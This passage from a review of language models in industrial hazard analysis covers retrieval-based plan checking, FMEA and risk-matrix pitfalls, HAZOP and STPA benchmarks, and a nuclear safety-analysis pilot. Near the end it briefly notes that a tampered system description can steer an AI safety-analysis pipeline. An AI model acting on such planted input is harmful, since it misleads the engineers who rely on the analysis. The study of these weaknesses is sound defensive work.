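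*Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessment* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that task. It describes a system that helps assessors decide whether the documents for a piece of software, such as railway signalling, meet a safety standard. The system searches the project's documents and the standard separately, then gives the model passages from both. In an earlier version, the model sometimes treated the standard's text as evidence about the project. A hazard pipeline that made the same mistake would treat "crews must monitor the air continuously" in the site policy as evidence that this crew will do so.

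To reduce such errors, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on examples that mixed relevant passages with irrelevant ones. They wrote most of the questions by rephrasing the standard's "shall" statements as "Does the user documentation contain…". GPT-4o wrote the training answers. Safety assessors checked about a tenth of them, changed roughly 30% of those and found that 5% needed major changes. The team trained on the unchecked answers as they were, so if the sample was typical, about 150 of them were seriously flawed.

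In a test reported in a 2025 preprint (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues), one assessor, who didn't know which model had written each answer, marked the answers to 56 questions from 0 to 10. The average rose from 6.50 to 6.98, or 7%. With one assessor, 56 questions and no measure of spread, chance could explain this difference. The abstract of the 2026 version reports an improvement but gives no figure.

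Every training example contained at least one relevant passage, so the model was never trained on cases where the search found nothing useful. Such cases will be common when checking work plans, because a missing control leaves no passage to find. The model also receives only four passages from the project's documents, which ran to 1,055 pages in the test. A result of "no evidence" may therefore mean only that the search missed the relevant passage, and the check would then wrongly report the control as missing. Most work plans are short enough to give to a current model whole, which removes this source of error.

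In *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly*, Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tested systems that find hazards and recommend controls for people who take products apart alongside robots. The best version used GPT-4.1 with document search and a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) that the team built from safety standards. It scored 92 for hazard recall, 97 for compliance precision and zero for safety violations.

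If the recall figure is a percentage, the system missed about one hazard in twelve. The abstract doesn't say how many cases the team used or who judged the answers. Compliance precision is presumably the share of the system's own recommendations that meet the standards, so missed hazards don't lower it. It also doesn't measure how well the system checks a work plan, because a system that recommends good controls may still accept a bad one in someone else's plan.

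None of these studies measures how often a model accepts a control that wouldn't work. A site could test this by taking approved plans and weakening one control in each, for example by changing "monitor the air continuously" to "test the air before entry". The share of weakened controls that the pipeline accepts is its false "covered" rate for faults of that kind. If safety professionals confirm that the original controls were adequate, running the pipeline on the unaltered plans gives its false "missing" rate.

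### Outdated policies and controls that exist only on paper

Even a perfect reading of the documents would miss some failed controls. The Department of Energy's assessors at Oak Ridge read plans and procedures, interviewed staff and watched people work. They found some problems in the documents, but others were visible only on the job.

| What the assessors found | How someone could detect it |
|---|---|
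| A position paper relied on air samplers that the site had since removed from some laboratories | Compare the paper with a current equipment list |
| The same paper conflicted with the air-sampling procedure | Compare the two documents |
| One set of controls applied to work with dozens of hazardous chemicals | Read the assessment with knowledge of the chemicals |
| An air sampler sat above the glove port, away from the worker's breathing zone | Watch the job |
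| Only one of five workers checked their hands and arms for contamination as the procedure required | Watch the job |

Radiation-protection staff wrote the position paper in 2012. It allowed technicians to skip some air sampling, partly because every laboratory had fixed samplers. By 2019 the paper was out of date, but staff still followed it, and no formal reference linked it to the procedure it contradicted. A policy agent that retrieved only this paper would have reported that skipping the sampling was allowed, and would have cited a real document as support.

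Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group, warns that workers could get incomplete protection if an AI tool relied on outdated records or summarised a requirement incorrectly. Staff at Oak Ridge relied on an outdated record without using AI. A pipeline could repeat such a mistake in every plan it checks, but it could also compare hundreds of documents and report the conflicts. To find those conflicts, it needs each document's date and status, and it has to retrieve every policy on a topic rather than only the closest match.

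A plan can also satisfy a current rule without offering the best protection available, because the rule may lag behind newer equipment. When OSHA wrote a separate confined-space rule for construction in 2015, it adjusted the requirements to account for newer continuous-monitoring technology. But replacing a valve is usually maintenance, so the older rule for general industry would probably apply to the nitrogen pit.

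The chemical assessment contains an example of a control that matches a hazard only in general terms. It assumed that researchers would work briefly with small quantities, in a fume hood and with protective equipment. The project could use hydrofluoric acid, for which another of the laboratory's safety documents required special training and a supply of calcium gluconate to treat burns. A pipeline that paired "hydrofluoric acid" with "fume hood" would have wrongly marked the hazard as covered. Comparing the two documents could have revealed the missing treatment.

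Air samplers were misplaced in two laboratories. In one of them, people were working with actinium-225, a radioactive material for which the site had no approved test to measure how much a worker's body had absorbed. The permit required a sample of the air that the most exposed worker breathed, but the sampler was above the glove port while the worker was cutting a bag elsewhere. Comparing documents would not have revealed this error, because the control was correct on paper.

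The missed contamination checks were similar. The written procedure told workers to check their hands and forearms each time they took them out of the gloves. In interviews, the assessors found that the workers weren't fully aware of this requirement. Practice improved after the assessors raised the problem.

Assessments like this could also supply test cases. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control* (2026) describes how the department has since examined the same stages of work planning at Hanford, finishing in January 2026, and at SLAC in California. A site could give a pipeline the documents that the assessors read and count how many of their findings it reproduces. Findings that came only from watching people work would need a separate count, because a document checker couldn't be expected to make them.

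### What only a walkdown reveals

In a walkdown, the people responsible for a job visit the workplace with the plan before they start. They may find a blocked exit, a corroded ladder or a pipe that isn't on the drawing. Some conditions change too quickly for any plan to record. A plan can list falling rock as a hazard and require an inspection, but someone has to check the rock that day. In June and August 2023, loose soil and rock fell on miners at an underground laboratory in Nevada and injured several of them, according to enforcement slides published by EFCOG, a group of Department of Energy contractors.

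Photographs can give a pipeline information about some of these conditions. Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models that read both images and text detect hazards on construction sites in *Toward trustworthy construction safety hazard detection with visual-language models*. Their system looks up the relevant rule only after it has confirmed a hazard in the picture. The best version had a precision of 0.987 and an F1 of 0.941, so it rarely reported a hazard that wasn't there, but these figures imply a recall of about 0.90, meaning it missed about one in ten real hazards. Photographs also can't show how much oxygen is in the air or whether a closed valve is leaking inside.

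A pipeline can still make the walkdown more useful by turning each "can't tell" into something to check at the site. For the nitrogen pit, the crew might check whether the upstream valve seals, where they can fit a blank, where the bled gas goes and whether the fan's hose reaches the floor. They should also look for anything missing from the plan, such as a second nitrogen line running through the pit.

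## Ranking the risks

After a pipeline checks the controls, a safety professional may face a long list of hazards, gaps and open questions, and will usually spend the most time on the items at the top. The order can also affect what the pipeline does next. In HARNESS, the policy agent looks up rules for the failures on the critical list, so it may never look up the rules for a failure left off that list. Das and colleagues report no test of whether HARNESS ranks risks correctly.

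In tests of other systems, language models have mostly been better at naming hazards than at judging how likely or serious those hazards are. Some of the difficulty comes from the rating methods, which can rank hazards in a misleading order even when experts supply the ratings.

### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The analyst picks a likelihood and a severity and reads the risk level from the cell where they meet. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. It has five levels of likelihood: frequent, probable, occasional, remote and improbable. The next table condenses the matrix to one line for each severity and shows which likelihoods lead to each risk level.

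| Severity | High risk if | Medium risk if | Low risk if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Remote or likelier | Improbable | Never |
| Critical | Occasional or likelier | Remote | Improbable |
| Marginal | Frequent | Probable or occasional | Remote or less likely |
| Negligible | Never | Frequent | Probable or less likely |

For the nitrogen pit, a planner might rate oxygen deficiency as catastrophic but remote, which makes it a high risk. If the planner rated it improbable instead, it would drop to medium and rank below small welding burns, which are marginal but frequent. The matrix is also coarse, because eight of the 20 combinations of likelihood and severity count as high and it doesn't rank the hazards within that group.

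A matrix can even reverse the true order of two risks. In an example that Krisper takes from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. A one-ounce spill is negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high one. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The ratings are reversed because the "frequent" level covers everything from weekly to several times an hour.

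### Multiplying three ratings

FMEA traditionally uses a risk priority number, which is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10:

priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

A high detection rating means that people would probably not notice the failure in time. The next table compares two hazards of the nitrogen job using invented ratings.

| Hazard | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
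|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding burns | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Oxygen deficiency | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Oxygen deficiency, one more point of occurrence | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |

With the original ratings, burns rank above suffocation. A single extra point for occurrence reverses the order and puts oxygen deficiency well ahead.

Raising a rating from *r* to *r* + 1 multiplies the priority number by (*r* + 1)/*r*. Going from 2 to 3 adds 50%, but going from 8 to 9 adds only 12.5%. Rare, deadly hazards have low occurrence ratings, so their rank is especially sensitive to a one-point change in that rating.

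Small errors in all the ratings can make the order close to arbitrary. Suppose a model is equally likely to give each of the six original ratings one point below the figure in the table, the same as it, or one point above, independently of the others. Burns then rank higher in 407 of the 729 possible combinations (56%), oxygen deficiency ranks higher in 284 (39%), and the two tie in the other 38.

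The detection rating can introduce a larger mistake, because any error in judging a control carries over into the ranking. Giving oxygen deficiency a 3 means assuming that the crew's portable meter will catch bad air, but a single test before entry can't ensure that it will. A planner who recognised this might give an 8, which would raise the priority number from 54 to 144.

A severe and common failure can also rank low if it is easy to detect. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied software that plans radiotherapy. Their experts gave one possible failure, staff not fully understanding the procedures or training material, ratings of 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detection. The product is 72, well below the team's high-risk threshold of 125. Krisper objects to this feature of FMEA because being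 able to detect a hazard doesn't make it smaller. Early detection does reduce harm if people act on it in time, but using a rating of 1 to lower the score means assuming that they will.

### Why the multiplication is disputed

The ratings are ordinal, so they show the order of things but not how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings treats them as if they were measured quantities.

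The ranking can therefore depend on the numbers chosen for each level. If the top two severity levels were numbered 20 and 30 instead of 9 and 10, the levels would stay in the same order, but oxygen deficiency would score 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 and rank above burns.

Very different hazards can also get the same number. Twenty-four combinations of ratings multiply to 60, including 10 × 1 × 6 for a catastrophe that almost never happens and 2 × 10 × 3 for a nuisance that happens all the time.

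Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) acknowledge both problems but still use priority numbers in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*. They had experts rate 44 possible failures in proton therapy, a form of radiotherapy, first with no check on the patient's treatment plan and then with each of three kinds of check. The total risk score, weighted by the starting risks, fell by 40.3% with checks based on machine log files, 34.7% with physical measurements and 8.5% with a second dose calculation. They defend the method as a transparent comparison against a common baseline and don't present the percentages as changes in the probability of harm.

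This is a reasonable use, though the percentages would change if the scales had different numbers. The direction of a change is more dependable, because a control that lowers one rating without changing the other two reduces the priority number however the levels are numbered. The dispute matters most when one hazard is more severe and another more frequent, as with oxygen deficiency and burns. Such trade-offs are common in industrial safety, and Krisper warns that scoring can do worse than random when one factor tends to rise as another falls.

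Krisper would replace the scores with estimated quantities. A planner might estimate, for example, that between 1% and 5% of closed valves on this line leak, and software would simulate thousands of possible outcomes. The results show how uncertain the risk is, which a single score doesn't. But many sites lack the data for such estimates, and a language model can easily produce a precise range without any evidence for it.

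### Better at listing hazards than at rating them

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had product-safety experts judge an FMEA that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in November 2023. The products included hammers, dehumidifiers and fire extinguishers. Thirteen experts returned 24 assessments.

The experts rated the completeness of the list of failures as good or better in 79% of the assessments. They rated the numerical scores lower, as poor or fair in 54% of assessments for severity, 70% for likelihood and 65% for detection. One expert complained that the model gave a severity of only 5 to a drainage fault that could flood a house, apparently because it scored the damage to the product and not to its surroundings. The same mistake in the nitrogen pit would make a leaking valve look like a minor equipment fault.

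ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and the prompt asked it for an FMEA table for a type of product without defining the rating scales or supplying injury data. The experts also gave no failure ratings of their own, so the survey shows that they were dissatisfied but not how large the errors were.

In the radiotherapy study, Nair and colleagues used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, both from 2025. The models proposed 79 usable failures that earlier expert analyses had not listed, and rated each one. The experts then agreed on their own ratings without consulting the models' scores.

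| | Models' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Priority number | 110 | 36 |

The models' average priority number was about three times the experts'. Part of the gap comes from the team keeping the higher number when it merged versions of the same failure that had different priority numbers.

If a model inflated every number by the same factor, it would still rank the failures correctly, but a fixed threshold would flag too many of them. The averages don't show whether the models and the experts ranked the failures similarly, which would be more useful to know for a hazard pipeline.

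In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), the average cybersecurity risk ratings of five models also differed significantly from those of a group of human experts. The gap found in radiotherapy may not apply to a site's own work, so the site has to compare its own model with its own experts.

### When the prompt supplies the rules

Machinery designers often have to work out a required performance level, which specifies how reliable a safety function must be, such as the one that stops a press when someone reaches in. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, they judge whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether exposure is rare or frequent, and whether a person could avoid the harm. They then use a fixed chart to find the level, from a to e.

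A 2025 test of this task covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini. On 100 standardised descriptions, all six scored about 99% or higher when the prompt included the rules. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but left out the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% to 99%. On another 100 descriptions, written by an engineer in everyday language, several models scored only 55% to 60% without the rules. Including the rules again improved accuracy considerably.

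The near-perfect scores came from an easy task. The standardised descriptions stated the severity, exposure and chance of avoidance, so the models only had to look up the answer in the chart, which ordinary software does without error. Hazard analysts need help with the earlier step of judging those three factors from a description of the job.

### SAFARI: rating real industrial cases

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provided a harder test, with 3,000 cases from real car-industry projects. All concerned a vehicle that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Certified engineers had rated each case for severity, exposure (how often the driving situation occurs) and controllability (how hard it would be for people to avoid harm). Under the standard ISO 26262, these ratings determine a safety class from A to D, except for the least risky cases, which need no special safety measures.

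Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were scored on how well they reproduced the ratings on 1,000 test cases. Each prompt contained three solved examples. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Rating | Best model's score | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
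| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| Safety class | 0.261 | 0.171 |

The hand-written rules use only a few facts, such as the difference in speed and the type of road. They still beat 13 of the 18 model-prompt combinations on controllability and five on the final safety class.

In one example, a single wrong rating raised the class from B to D, the strictest. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h as a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated exposure 4, severity 3 and controllability 1, which add up to 8, or class B. The model gave the same ratings for exposure and severity but rated controllability 3, which did not account for the time the driver had to react. This raised the total to 10, or class D.

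That error was on the cautious side, but the models also made dangerous ones. Across all nine, the models assigned no safety requirement to 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had put in classes A to C. This rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, yet a model prompted that way had the highest accuracy on the safety class, 53.3%. As with the station reports at Ontario Power Generation, accuracy can hide such errors because cases with no requirement are common in the data.

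Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time before settling their differences, so the ratings aren't purely subjective. But earlier workshops had already analysed these cases, and engineers working without those analyses might agree less. Some of the models' errors may also come from not knowing the projects' conventions, which three examples can hardly convey.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models are better at describing hazards than at rating them is true of only some parts of the description. Most models identified the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the engineers' account of how the hazardous event unfolds. The models often left out details that also affect the ratings, such as a downhill road or the distance to the next car.

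### Which hazards models put first

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the work of a national laboratory. It tested 19 models with multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. No model tested on identifying hazards in the scenarios scored above 70%. The models date from the time of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may well do better.

GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored highest, at 67.9%, partly because it wrote long lists, which are more likely to include the right hazards. When every model had to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. Limiting the list to three tests whether a model can choose among hazards. Most models' scores rose more when the list grew from three hazards to five than when it grew from five to ten.

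Models averaged 70% on the most common hazards and 56% on the most likely incidents. In the multiple-choice questions, misplaced safety priorities were the most frequent cause of error. In the scenarios, Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to dwell on hazards that seemed especially dangerous and neglect others. On the nitrogen job, a model might write several paragraphs about welding fires and one line about the air.

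### Several raised readings at once

Some risks come from a combination of conditions, none of which would be alarming alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tests five models on such risks, using 60 scenarios and 1,800 calls in total: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and the small Llama 3.1 8B.

When one reading broke its limit, all five models compared it with the limit correctly at least 97.5% of the time. They did far worse when several readings were high but each stayed below its limit. In one such scenario, carbon monoxide stood at 56 parts per million (ppm) against a limit of 70, and carbon dioxide, fine dust and solvent vapours were also at about 80% of their limits. For substances with similar effects on the body, OSHA adds up the fractions:

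*E* = *C₁*/*L₁* + *C₂*/*L₂* + … + *Cₙ*/*Lₙ*,

where *C* is a concentration and *L* its limit. A total above 1 is a cause for concern, and this scenario comes to 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23. The models typically went through the readings one by one, found each within its limit and called the room safe. DeepSeek was a partial exception, with a score of 0.592 for recommending suitable actions. The other four scored between 0 and 0.167.

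The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern. In these scenarios, the models also scored below 0.3 for comparing each reading with its own limit, although Iqbal reports that they correctly described the readings as within range. The scoring program may have rejected some correct answers. The formula is also questionable here, because carbon monoxide and dust harm the body in different ways. OSHA's eight-hour limit for carbon monoxide is 50 ppm, so 56 ppm could be too much on its own. Iqbal recommends that an industrial hygienist check the scenarios.

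GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024. SAFARI covers newer models from some of the same developers, but it tests a different skill, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still miss combined readings. Iqbal has published the scenarios and the scoring program, which a site could correct and run on its current model. For substances that do act alike, ordinary software should calculate the sum anyway.

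### Making the order more dependable

A site can test how stable a ranking is by having the model rate the same hazards several times, in a different order each time. If oxygen deficiency gets an occurrence rating of 2 in six of ten runs and 3 in the other four, its priority number is 54 in some runs and 81 in others. The report should show both numbers and mark the hazard's position in the ranking as uncertain. Reducing the model's randomness would make the runs agree more often, but the rating would be no better justified. Repetition also doesn't correct a bias shared by all the runs. If the model rates severity three points too high every time, the average will be three points too high as well.

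Written anchors describe each level of a scale, which leaves less room for interpretation. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, lists less subjective and more consistent scoring among the benefits of machine learning in FMEA. But a model can consistently apply a vague scale differently from the site's experts, so the descriptions must leave no gaps. Krisper points out that ISO 26262 describes one exposure level as "a few times a year" and the next as "once a month or more often", which leaves it unclear where six times a year belongs. Anchors alone aren't enough, since the models in the radiotherapy study had a published scale and still differed widely from the experts. Adding a few of the site's own rated cases to the prompt should help convey how its experts apply the scale.

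Occurrence ratings should come from site records where possible. If maintenance staff found leaks in four of 200 closed valves, the rate is 2%, and software can convert that into a rating. Calculating a rate requires the number of jobs as well as the number of incidents. Even if 50 pit entries have gone without an oxygen alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 6% per entry, at the usual 95% confidence level. Where the site has no data, the model should output "no data" instead of a low rating.

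A low priority number should never be a reason to drop a hazard that could kill someone. The simplest rule is to sort hazards by severity, judged as if the controls had failed, and to use the other ratings only to order hazards of equal severity. Oxygen deficiency would then rank above burns whether its occurrence rating was 2 or 3. The rule depends on a correct severity rating, so a person should confirm any rating that takes a hazard out of the fatal group.

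On many jobs, that group will be large. In the nitrogen pit, stored pressure, fire, electric shock and falls can also kill, so sorting by severity alone would leave five of the six hazards near the top. The safety professional can then start with the hazards that have the weakest controls, which on this job are the single air test and the missing blank.

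## Analysing a whole process or facility

A work plan describes one job, and its text contains most of what a checker needs. To analyse a whole process, people instead start from drawings and work out how gas, liquid and heat will behave after a fault, sometimes in parts of the plant far from it. Language models can now write the worksheets for such an analysis in minutes, but in one test from 2026, no more than 37% of the accident scenarios they proposed were valid. The nuclear studies have mostly tested whether models can draft and look things up, rather than whether they can find hazards.

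### One row of a HAZOP

Suppose the nitrogen in the pit comes from liquid nitrogen that the plant stores at −196 °C. A vaporiser warms the liquid with outside air and sends the gas into a steel header, the main pipe that runs through the pit and feeds several users. A HAZOP of this invented system might contain the following row.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section of plant | Vaporiser and steel header |
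| Design intent | Supply up to 500 kg of nitrogen gas an hour at about 11 °C |
| Deviation | Lower temperature |
| Cause | Two users purge their equipment at once and draw 800 kg an hour |
| Consequence | Very cold nitrogen makes the steel brittle, the header breaks and gas fills the pit |
| Safeguard | A low-temperature trip closes the vaporiser's outlet valve |

To fill the row, a pipeline has to do six things:

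1. Read the drawings and list the equipment, valves and instruments with their connections.
2. Divide the plant into sections and state what each should do.
3. Combine guide words with quantities to get deviations.
4. Look for causes of each deviation, including causes in other sections.
5. Follow the consequences through the plant.
6. List the safeguards that the documents show.

Ordinary software can do step 3. Steps 4 and 5 are harder because they depend on physics. If the vaporiser takes in *Q* = 207,000 kilojoules of heat an hour and the nitrogen flow is *m* kilograms an hour, the gas leaves at roughly

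*T* = −196 + (*Q*/*m* − 199) / 1.04 °C,

where 199 is the heat in kilojoules that boils a kilogram of liquid nitrogen and 1.04 is the heat that warms a kilogram of the gas by one degree. At 500 kg an hour, the gas leaves at about 11 °C. At 800 kg an hour, it leaves at about −139 °C, far below the −29 °C or so at which ordinary carbon steel can become brittle. A real vaporiser would take in somewhat more heat as the gas got colder, so this is only an estimate. But a model that reasons only in words could easily write "slightly colder gas, no significant consequence".

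The safeguard can also create a hazard elsewhere. Suppose one of the users is a solvent tank that needs nitrogen to keep air out. When the trip closes the valve, the header is safe, but the tank may draw in air and form a flammable mixture. The safeguard in one row is then the cause of "no flow" in another row, which may concern a different drawing.

Some of the information needed for a hazard analysis isn't on any drawing. The UK's Ministry of Defence describes a HAZOP team as people from several disciplines with substantial experience of the system. An operator on the team might know that two users often purge on the same morning, but the model will have that information only if someone provides it.

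### Reading drawings and simulating faults

The main drawing for a HAZOP is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every pipe, valve and instrument as a symbol. Zhu (2026) explains that companies and contractors draw the symbols and write the labels differently, and that drawing quality varies. Engineers resolve the differences from context, but software often can't. If the software misses one line between the header and the solvent tank, nothing in its output will prompt the later steps to consider the tank.

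In *Talking like Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs)*, Alimin, Schulze Balhorn and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this difficulty by starting from drawings in DEXPI, a standard digital format. They turn each drawing into a graph of equipment items and their connections, and let a language model query it. A question such as "what lies downstream of this valve?" then has an exact answer. They name HAZOP as a future use. Many older plants have only scanned drawings, so someone would first have to convert and check them.

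A process simulator can calculate how a fault would change conditions in a facility. *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation*, from the Norwegian energy company Equinor, documents a workflow that uses the simulator NeqSim. An agent or engineer extracts the sections, equipment and safeguards from the drawings and builds a model of the process. The software runs the model under normal conditions, then copies it and introduces a fault into each copy, such as a stuck valve, a pump trip or a loss of heating. It records the resulting pressures and temperatures and writes worksheet rows with references to the source documents.

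This is a sensible division of labour, because the −139 °C would come from a simulator calculation instead of a guess. However, the simulator covers only the scenarios people put into it. The failure modes Equinor lists are mostly equipment faults, so the scenarios might not include two users purging at once unless an engineer added that case. The simulator's calculation of the gas temperature also does not account for the header being made of ordinary steel, so another step would have to check the material.

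Some simulations fail to reach a solution, and Equinor asks people to review these by hand. An extreme fault may push the model outside the conditions it can handle, so the missing results could include some of the worst accidents. A HAZOP team must also check the section boundaries, causes, safeguards and risk ranking. The documentation reports no test of how many hazards the workflow finds.

### Close to the experts' wording, but mostly invalid

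In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models without a simulator or a human team. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt. They then compared each model's worksheets with one that experts had prepared.

All four models had F1 scores above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were semantically valid.

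The two results can both be true because similar sentences can describe very different events. Compare these two:

- Outlet valve sticks open and cold nitrogen reaches the steel header.
- Outlet valve sticks closed and cold nitrogen reaches the steel header.

Ten of the eleven words match, so an F1 score based on matching words would be 91%. But the second scenario is impossible, because a closed valve stops the flow. More sophisticated similarity measures based on embeddings can also rate such a pair as very close.

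The study's abstract doesn't define "semantically valid". The term most naturally means that the cause could occur in this plant and would lead to the stated consequence. It is also unclear whether a scenario could count as valid if it was missing from the experts' worksheet.

Gemini generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. The abstract doesn't list the valid share for each model, but at the reported range of 0.19 to 0.37, about 7 to 13 of those scenarios would be valid. The valid share is a form of precision, so it doesn't measure how many of the experts' scenarios the models missed.

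The models' safeguards leaned heavily toward procedural measures, which rank low in the hierarchy of controls. In a HAZOP, this bias can also mislead the team, because the safeguards column normally records protection that already exists. A piping and instrumentation diagram shows relief valves and trips but not training or inspection rounds. If a model working from the drawing alone enters "operator training", it has no evidence that the training exists, but the team may count it as existing protection and decide that the row needs no further action.

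Current models would probably produce more valid scenarios. The Llama model wrote a worksheet for about one cent, so a site could afford a far more expensive model and several checks of every row.

### Better prompts and faster worksheets

Dividing the work into steps is one way to improve on a single standard prompt. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a case study for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, applies this approach to a deployable water production system. The researchers broke the problem into small questions, gave the model examples of good answers and had it reason step by step. People who knew the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Coverage is the right measure, but the abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell from it whether these prompts solved the problem that Lee and colleagues found.

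*AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, an article in The Chemical Engineer, describes HAZOP.AI, a tool that also used separate steps, with an independent check on the accuracy of the results. Its developers report that the output improved dramatically over a week of adjusting the instructions. The model still sometimes proposed failures that weren't credible, and it sometimes reached conclusions that its information couldn't support.

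An engineer can usually strike out an impossible failure quickly, but an unsupported conclusion about a safeguard can do more harm. For example, the model might write that a relief valve is large enough when the drawing gives no size. The entry would look complete, and a reviewer would have to open another document to find out that nobody had checked the valve's size.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, Technical University of Denmark, 2026) compares models and workflows. Its multi-step workflow can write about 200 worksheet rows for one process in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin had few industrial worksheets to check the results against, so they compared the workflows with each other and relied on experts' qualitative judgment.

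Because the workflow drafts rows so quickly, the team's work shifts from writing to checking. At three minutes a row, reviewing 200 rows takes ten hours. If the share of valid rows were as low as in Lee and colleagues' test, the reviewers would keep between 38 and 74 of the 200. This workflow may well do better, but its drafting speed doesn't measure validity. A team that spends its sessions correcting rows also has less time to think of deviations missing from the draft.

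### Methods that look for interactions

HAZOP examines one section and one deviation at a time, which makes it easy to overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. The closing valve and the solvent tank are an example. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with such cases by modelling who or what controls each part of the system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its chain of reasoning, which for the nitrogen system might run as follows:

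1. **Loss:** someone dies.
2. **Hazard:** air enters the solvent tank and forms a flammable mixture.
3. **Unsafe control action:** the low-temperature trip closes the nitrogen valve while a pump is emptying the tank.
4. **Safety constraint:** the pump must stop whenever the nitrogen supply closes.

Nothing in this example has failed. The trip protects the header exactly as its designer intended.

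Analysts using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describe everyday work as linked functions and consider how ordinary variations in several of them could combine. For example, two users might each purge a little earlier than usual and together overload the vaporiser.

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, a University of York study, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out both methods on their own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but both models failed to use systems thinking or to follow up on their own earlier outputs.

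The second failure is especially damaging in STPA because each step uses the one before it. If the model identifies closing the valve as an unsafe control action but omits it when writing the constraints, the finished analysis will lack the constraint needed to protect the tank. A pipeline can reduce this risk by numbering each unsafe control action and using ordinary software to check that at least one constraint refers to it, but this check can't make up for a lack of systems thinking.

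Results have been better when people take part. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA with an early version of ChatGPT to automatic emergency braking and to a system that manages electricity demand. They found that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention, but that with careful design it may outperform human experts. In Sujan, Slater and Crumpton's *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, analysts questioned the models interactively on examples from healthcare and aviation. The exploratory findings were more favourable than those of the York study, although an interactive test can't separate the model's contribution from the analyst's.

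A facility's hazards also include human errors. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios in which a tube breaks in a nuclear plant's steam generator. The model then analysed how the operators might fail, using a method from the US nuclear field, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis. One weakness was in identifying human failure events, the step that determines which errors the rest of the analysis considers.

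STPA can also find hazards in the pipeline itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied it to AI safety tools and found hazards including a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out with unresolved validation errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Someone could also supply an outdated drawing by mistake, in which case every agent may do its job correctly but analyse the plant as it used to be.

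### Drafting a nuclear safety analysis at Idaho

In a presentation, Yadav (2026) of Idaho National Laboratory lists five elements of nuclear safety analysis: physics-based analysis, accident sequences, failure modes and effects, fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) and the safety analysis report. Most tests of language models on nuclear documents concern the report.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Idaho in February 2026. A Microsoft tool drafted one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis for DOME, a facility for testing small reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The researchers assumed that DOME would hold a generic gas-cooled reactor. The chapter describes the plant and site in general terms and outlines the safety case.

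The tool divided the work among agents for coordination, research, writing and review, all running on GPT-4o. Its source documents included a hazards evaluation and a failure modes and effects analysis, so people had already done the hazard analysis and the tool's task was to describe the results.

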